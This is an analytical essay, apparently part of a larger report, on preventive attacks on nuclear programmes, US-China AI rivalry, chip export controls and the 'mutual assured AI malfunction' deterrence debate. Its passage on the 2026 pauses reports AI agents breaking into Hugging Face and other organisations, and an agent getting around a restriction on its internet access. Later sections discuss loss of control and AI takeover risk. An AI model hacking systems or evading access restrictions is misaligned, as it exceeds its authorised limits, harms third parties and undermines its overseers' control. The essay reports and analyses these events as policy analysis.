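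However, Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing indicated an Iranian attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This is good evidence that Iran is not restoring its old plants, but weaker evidence about new ones, because Iraq hid a weapons programme for most of a decade while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Iran also gives a less alarming explanation for refusing to admit inspectors, saying that it cannot open its nuclear sites while the American president is threatening to bomb them.

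### What a wider comparison adds

Attacks on nuclear facilities are more common than the famous cases suggest. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which governments targeted the facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts only three because it leaves out attacks made during wider wars, such as the Iran-Iraq War. The three are the sabotage at Vemork, the attack on Osirak, and Israel's destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

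*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether such attacks work in general. The question is hard to answer because there are so few cases, and each requires an estimate of how quickly the programme would have advanced without the attack. Experts still disagree about this for Osirak more than forty years later, even though Iraqi scientists are free to talk.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive, especially if the attack frightens off foreign suppliers. The outcome is uncertain for a country partway to making its own bomb material. A country that has already mastered the process can rebuild quickly, and by then powerful people have careers and money invested in the programme.

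This seems to contradict the table above, where an attack gains most against a country that is close to a bomb. But the table assumes that an attack delays every country by one year. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, a beginner loses many years (a large D), while an advanced country loses only months and may work much faster afterwards (a large m). Syria fits, since it never rebuilt its reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 may also explain this. Iran fits as far as the delay is concerned. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer named it as a country that could make bomb material but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb, and warned that an attack might bring them to agree. Nearly a year and a half after the first strikes, nobody outside Iran knows whether they have.

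She recommends offering the target something in return for giving up the bomb, and cites the agreement that restrained North Korea's programme in the 1990s. But that agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### Targets that can retaliate

Fear of retaliation has not usually protected countries that are still working on a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Governments were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use a nuclear weapon or behave aggressively in other ways.

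The attackers in 2026 accepted a good deal of retaliation. By November, Iran had fired at least 2,200 ballistic missiles and more than 4,900 attack drones, according to Bloomberg Economics figures cited by The Jewish Chronicle. The United States and its allies had used at least 1,000 Patriot interceptors to stop them. At about $4 million each, the interceptors cost $4 billion, and American factories need a year and a half to replace them.

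A country that already has nuclear weapons can do far more damage with far fewer missiles, so an attacker would have to destroy every warhead to be safe. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is about 60% when the target has ten. With 50 warheads it falls to 8%, and on average two or three survive. A delay of a few months, or even a few years, is not worth that risk.

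Rivals may instead agree not to attack each other's facilities, as India and Pakistan did. Indian leaders considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but Pakistan could have hit Indian reactors in reply. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, though both kept building bombs. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, even in years when their soldiers were fighting.

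A government that wants to stop a rival from getting a nuclear bomb has to act before the bomb is built, when it knows least about how far the work has gone. The rival is safest if it hides the work and finishes quickly. Where both sides already have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do, even an attack on something other than a weapon, such as an AI data centre, could start a nuclear war.

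## The United States and China, 2022 to 2026

Private companies pay for nearly all the work on the most powerful AI systems, and they compete mainly with each other. American officials often describe AI as a race against China, and some have asked for a new Manhattan Project. But rivalry with China has done less to motivate the companies than to give the government a reason not to slow them down.

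### American policy since 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It proposed giving AI companies long-term government contracts and top priority for supplies. The original Manhattan Project had received such priority in 1942.

The Trump administration has adopted the language of a race but left most of the work to companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, it promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and to make data centres easier to build. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of the most powerful models.

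Trump's Genesis Mission came closer to the commission's idea, at least in words. His order of 24 November 2025 called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them, and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The aim is faster progress in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and materials. The order did not set up a project to build superintelligence, and a president cannot create new spending by order.

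The armed forces have pressed for speed more directly. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to make the newest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The government thus knowingly accepted a hazard for the sake of speed, but the strategy is about using models that companies have already released, not training more powerful ones. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

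RAND has since studied other options for the United States. As summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, they include dominating all rivals, building superintelligence jointly with China, and agreeing a worldwide halt that each side could verify. The harshest would stop American work above a certain level and destroy foreign programmes if necessary. RAND chose none of these. It recommended immediate funding for safety research, ways to verify agreements, and emergency plans, so that the government could still choose later.

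Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current policy is closest to an option RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He leaves out the safety research in the AI Action Plan, though the plan gave no funding figure for it.

### Military money and company money

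Four American technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips for AI. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that this is 77% more than the year before. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, most of it for drones. This is less than a fiftieth of the $725 billion. In 2025 the Pentagon also offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together equal at most about 0.1% of the $725 billion.

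The companies plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of American GDP, several times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. Some of the money goes to buildings abroad and to ordinary computing, so the share for AI is smaller. Even so, companies are spending on the scale of a wartime crash programme in the hope of profit.

The comparison suggests that military demand is not causing AI's rapid progress. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers if China gave up AI. Even if the Pentagon's AI budget quadrupled, it would be less than a tenth of what the four companies planned to invest.

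The armed forces may be very interested in AI even though they spend little on it. The Pentagon can let companies pay for its development because the same model can write software for a bank and analyse intelligence for an army. The first atomic bomb had no commercial buyers, so the government had to pay for it.

The government can also pressure a company without paying it much. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain in response, and Anthropic went to court. Military rivalry may therefore affect what limits companies place on AI more than how fast they develop it.

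### Competition and corner-cutting

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues cite his 2025 essay, *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, to support the claim that both commercial competition and an arms race could have this effect.

Brundage described how this could happen in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which he wrote with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield. Customers, courts and regulators normally punish companies that sell dangerous products. With AI, customers may be unable to judge the danger and regulators may be slow to understand it. A company that spends extra time on safety may then lose the market to one that does not. Each company therefore has reason to do less safety work than it would if it could trust the others to do theirs.

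This problem can arise without military rivalry, but rivalry between states makes it harder to solve. A government can make all the companies in its country follow the same safety rules, but no authority can impose shared rules on the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues add that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue against domestic rules by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors.

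Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change resembles a result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

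Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. But its condition for pausing, a significant lead, is rarely met in a close race. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place with 53 points each on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for AI models published by the company Artificial Analysis. If that index is a fair guide, Anthropic did not then meet its condition, because it was level with another American company.

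### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release. According to its account, *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, it halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

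OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. The company paused other training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release, planned for October, of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits.

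These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI gave up time and a product launch while its rivals kept working. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. But each pause followed a failure the company could see. Developers would not get the same warning from a model that behaved well in tests and became dangerous later.

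On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither company could carry out the rest of the plan alone.

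Trump rejected the idea within days. Rendall and colleagues quote his reply that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and would keep doing so. Rivalry with China clearly worked against caution in this case, because the heads of two leading companies were asking for help to slow a commercial race and the president answered that the country had to stay ahead.

In November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks on the United States and that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may well help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a leading American laboratory.

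### Controls on chips

Export controls are the main American countermeasure against Chinese AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it rarely granted them. The rule used a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so slow connections can leave fast chips idle. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The A100, made by the leading AI chip maker, Nvidia, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

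Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections but the same computing power. A year later the Commerce Department closed this loophole by restricting powerful chips regardless of connection speed. Nvidia then made the H20, which had fast connections but low computing power.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
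| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | Allowed, except for part of 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Allowed with a licence under a policy Trump announced in December 2025 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how engineers could work around the first rule. In 2024 it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. To cope with the slow connections, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data transfers. The model came close to the best American ones in several tests. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, so the controls did hold it back.

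Trump permitted sales to China of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's score. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help build one.

But China has bought few H200s. Bessent said in November 2026 that there was a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". He was defending American policy, so he had reason to present the sales as harmless. If he is right, China has accepted slower progress now to depend less on the United States later.

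Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

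### Copying and the gap between the two countries

A company can copy some of a rival's progress without stealing the rival's model. In a method called distillation, it asks that model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

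Anthropic favours strict export controls, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American work. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, too few to explain how DeepSeek learned to build good models.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If a company kept its best model to itself and used it for AI research, a rival could not train its own model on the answers and would have to steal the original or develop the same methods. Copying might therefore become less effective just as AI research began to accelerate.

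The research organisation Epoch AI measured how much later Chinese models reached the same level as American models on its Capabilities Index. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months.

More recent scores still show a clear American lead. At the end of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points on the Intelligence Index. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives 46.3 for Xiaomi's best model, which Xiaomi ranked above two other leading Chinese models. The difference of about 12 points cannot be converted directly into months. Both scores are also for released models, and companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones.

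These gaps do not show how well the export controls have worked, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips before each rule took effect and rented others abroad. Good engineering and distillation also let them make more progress with the chips they had. The controls may have kept the gap from closing, even if they did not widen it.

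Access to chips could matter more if AI comes to do most AI research, because it would then limit how many AI researchers each country could run, as well as how large a model it could train.

At today's speed of research, a seven-month lead would leave the United States some room for caution, since a two-week pause would use up about a fifteenth of it. Trump's argument that the country must stay ahead is therefore a weak objection to short pauses like those OpenAI and Anthropic made. It is a stronger objection to stopping for a year, unless China stopped too. If American research ran at ten times today's speed, the same lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's speed, and the government would have more reason to protect it.

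### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Americans who talk of a race assume that China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies claims about the AI race and concludes that people associated with the United States have almost entirely created the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance.

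Chinese policy gives some support to this view. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Its main targets concern how widely people use AI agents and devices, not how capable the best model is. Chinese companies have also published many of their strongest models for anyone to download, while a state seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best models secret. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to use open-source AI and said that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

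Publishing models can also help a country that is behind by winning users abroad and making it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. China might publish less if it were ahead.

Some Chinese companies do say they want superintelligence. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described it as his company's goal. Alibaba had promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in computing over three years, which was less than a tenth of what the four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

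Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). This is military rivalry over existing AI, and a country can take part in it without trying to build superintelligence.

The evidence suggests that China's government wants to catch up in chips, spread AI through its economy and strengthen its army, and that a few companies have more ambitious goals. It does not show a crash programme for superintelligence. The Allies were wrong about Germany in 1942 partly because they assumed it saw the same opportunity they did, and Americans could be making the same mistake about China. But a secret programme could exist without public evidence, particularly if it used ordinary commercial data centres.

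Rendall and colleagues warn that if enough Americans wrongly insist that a race has begun, China may feel forced to race. They think the technology industry has promoted this story, partly because it helps companies argue against regulation. They cite an August 2026 statement in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". By September, however, Amodei and Altman were asking to slow down, and the strongest demand to stay ahead came from the president.

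### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 they held the first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasts these talks with Trump's public rejection of such guardrails.

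Trump and Xi made the talks more formal when they met in Washington later that month. They established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are only about systems more capable than people.

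The two governments disagree about where a wider agreement should come from. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

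Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

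Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account did not mention military limits and said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

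The agreement's effect would depend largely on what counts as human involvement. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave each strike to a machine, or might have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations the agreement covers or how anyone would check compliance. Liao thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

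The agreement covers more decisions than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side had an obvious interest in keeping that earlier promise. A rule for all major operations would be harder to keep, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

Neither agreement limits how capable AI can become. Bessent said keeping humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump sounded slightly more willing to accept limits after the meeting. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

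The incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from the company. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. The channel would have to be working before such an incident, and Chinese officials would have to believe the explanation.

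Slowing AI development would require much more. If the two countries are in the trust dilemma that Roussel and colleagues describe, each needs good evidence that the other has paused. Exchanging test methods might help officials get to know each other and agree on what they consider dangerous, but they would not learn from this how many chips the other side was using or what its most powerful unreleased model could do. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over chips still unresolved.

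## Could rivals stop an intelligence explosion, or withstand one?

The talks between Washington and Beijing have set no limit on how capable AI may become. Without one, a country that is falling behind could threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects, or it could let the leader go ahead and rely on its own nuclear weapons for protection. The case for each option weakens the case for the other, because a country that trusts its nuclear weapons has little reason to risk a war over data centres.

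### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who now leads AI at Meta) published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that the great powers were approaching what they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

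In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Promises to use this power peacefully would not reassure those rivals. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies too. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that other governments would have strong reasons to disrupt the project before it succeeded.

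Rivals could stop an intelligence explosion by escalating from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and finally to military strikes on data centres. Each step would serve as a warning to the developer that worse could follow. The threat alone might be enough, since a government has less reason to start a project it expects to lose before completion. If it went ahead anyway, it would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research.

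The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, recalls that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on frontier AI development, which member countries would enforce by airstrike if necessary. MAIM can begin without a treaty, though Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed. They hope this would hold back dangerous projects for some years, until governments can verify a more stable arrangement.

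MAIM depends on sabotaging a project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is only partly encouraging, since the 2025 strikes delayed an Iranian bomb by months and left other governments knowing less about the programme.

MAIM works only if a rival can see the project, recognise when it has become intolerable, reach it and act in time. The rival's threat must also be believable.

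### Seeing an intelligence explosion begin

Large AI projects are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, expect foreign intelligence agencies to notice a project's electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to also follow technical progress inside American projects, because American security probably won't be good enough to stop it.

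Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney are less confident. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they point out that developers may learn to spread their work over many sites or put it underground. Even if a project is visible, outsiders may struggle to judge how dangerous it is. A data centre that serves customers can look much like one that runs thousands of AIs doing research, so a rival would need information from inside the company. Even that might not be enough, since Cunningham and colleagues could only roughly estimate whether AI research had begun to sustain its own acceleration.

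A government might also see all of a rival's AI progress and misjudge where it is leading. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could watch an intelligence explosion begin without being alarmed.

### Choosing a red line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a developer can advance in steps that each seem too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem".

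Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. But research becomes autonomous gradually. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of research tasks at Anthropic with humans only supervising. If the red line is full autonomy, a company could avoid crossing it by keeping a few people to approve decisions they barely understand. A lower threshold, such as 50% or 80%, would require the two governments to agree on how to measure autonomy.

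Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can be useful, but the grid is an easy case because everybody would notice if it failed and rivals have had little reason to attack it in peacetime.

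They also expect governments to clarify their limits through talks and, if talks fail, through minor sabotage. But sabotage is an ambiguous message, because the victim might not notice it, might blame its own engineers, or might think a larger attack had begun.

### Reaching the target in time

Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are very exposed. The most powerful models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them, and the chips come from a fragile supply chain. Protecting all of this would take years and would slow development.

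In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The damage interrupted cloud services in the region, which shows that drones can disable commercial data centres not built to withstand a war. But these centres were within easy reach of Iran, and the countries involved were already fighting. The attacks are weak evidence of whether China could stop a project spread across the United States, or would dare to try in peacetime.

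Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks crippling American AI with missiles or bombs would take more than a few small strikes. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move its training elsewhere or rebuild. A strike small enough to avoid a major war might be too small to stop the project.

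A rival might also have little time. Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's argument that an AI system doing its own research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that most projections give months or years. Ord points out that developers must train and test each new model before it can help with the next one, which supports the slower estimate, at least for the early stages.

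Even six months could be too short for a rival to respond. Suppose it takes two months to notice that an explosion has begun, and two more to give warnings and try lesser kinds of sabotage. It then has two months to launch a strike against a developer whose AI may have become very good at defending computer networks. Drawing the red line earlier would give rivals more time, but they would then be threatening war over work that had not yet become dangerous, which makes mistakes more likely and the threat harder to believe.

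### Whether the threat would deter

Three RAND researchers assess MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of their objections is that a government would lose its AI project whether it gave in to a threat or suffered a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope that no attack succeeds.

A simple calculation shows how serious this objection is. Let V be the value a government places on getting superintelligence first, K the cost of the project, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and H any further harm that the sabotage does. If giving up is worth 0, the government should continue when

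(1 − q) × V > K + q × H

Suppose sabotage has a 90% chance of working and does no further harm. The government should still continue if it values success at more than ten times what the project costs. If it values success at a hundred times the cost, sabotage would deter it only if the expected further harm were at least nine times the cost. A government that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world might value success even more highly. The attacker would then have to threaten something much worse than the loss of some data centres, such as a war.

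Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined government. It makes the project more expensive, and it could steer developers away from the riskiest methods if rivals specifically threatened those. A developer that refused inspection and kept protecting its data centres despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they only slow a race, which is less than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests.

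The attacker also has to weigh the danger of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Suppose Chinese leaders think nuclear war would be twice as bad as American domination, and that an attack would cut the chance of domination from 60% to 30%. They should attack only if doing so adds less than 15 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Nobody could estimate these numbers well, and leaders who were less sure that superintelligence would lead to domination would accept much less risk. The governments that bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from their targets.

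Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what would push a state towards a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This is a problem for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage is believable only if leaders take superintelligence very seriously, and leaders who do are also the most likely to start a war over it.

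Mueller notes that China might not want to stop American AI. It could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to better use. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests counting the theft of a model as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also much less likely than bombing to start a war.

### Exposed or protected data centres

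Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that no government can rely on strong defences to race ahead. Several RAND researchers recommend the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

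Part of their case is that attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation. The attacker may stay hidden, and the threat of retaliation against only its AI industry may not frighten it, because a country losing the race could gain if both sides lost their data centres. Mueller and two colleagues have compared this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. A country with spare capacity in many places would instead give an attacker less to gain.

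Whether a government should protect its AI projects or leave them exposed to attack depends on what superintelligence could do. If it would let its owner dominate everyone, a well-protected American project would terrify China, and leaving the project exposed might prevent a war. If it would bring a smaller advantage, exposed data centres would only tempt an attacker. Mueller acknowledges that a government cannot make its projects as safe as possible while also leaving them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. Leaving them exposed would also be hard, because private companies own the data centres and have their own reasons to keep backups.

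### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that foreign sabotage is to be expected if the two assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are true: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. Supporters of the race sometimes treat sabotage as a problem to solve along the way.

If the assumptions are correct, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have reason to attack it, perhaps with limited strikes that they hoped would not lead to all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger:

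- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the argument for racing assumes that they do.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the United States may lose it.

Some American statements have given rivals reason to worry. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and that this could perhaps lead to an "eternal 1991". The phrase refers to a lasting version of the position the United States held after the Soviet Union collapsed. By September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

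The same assumptions imply a high risk of losing control. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to find out whether it is safe. An AI that could defeat another superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Even if the AI obeyed the few people in charge of it, they could use it to overpower Congress, the courts and the army.

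This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks racing is the safe choice, but it does not show that racing is always worse than not racing. Someone could accept every step and still favor racing, believing that China will not stop and that coming second would be more dangerous than a 10% risk of war. The argument is also less persuasive to a government that wants only a richer economy or better conventional weapons.

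Much depends on whether the alternative, a verified agreement to stop, is possible. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, and that governments afraid of a race would tolerate imperfect inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about inspecting AI in general, because they think civilian and military AI are so similar that thorough inspection would expose commercial and military secrets. Their description fits the present better, since companies are pursuing superintelligence with the same data centres and models they use to serve customers. An agreement would be easier to check if governments moved the most advanced research into separate facilities.

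### Nuclear retaliation against a superintelligent rival

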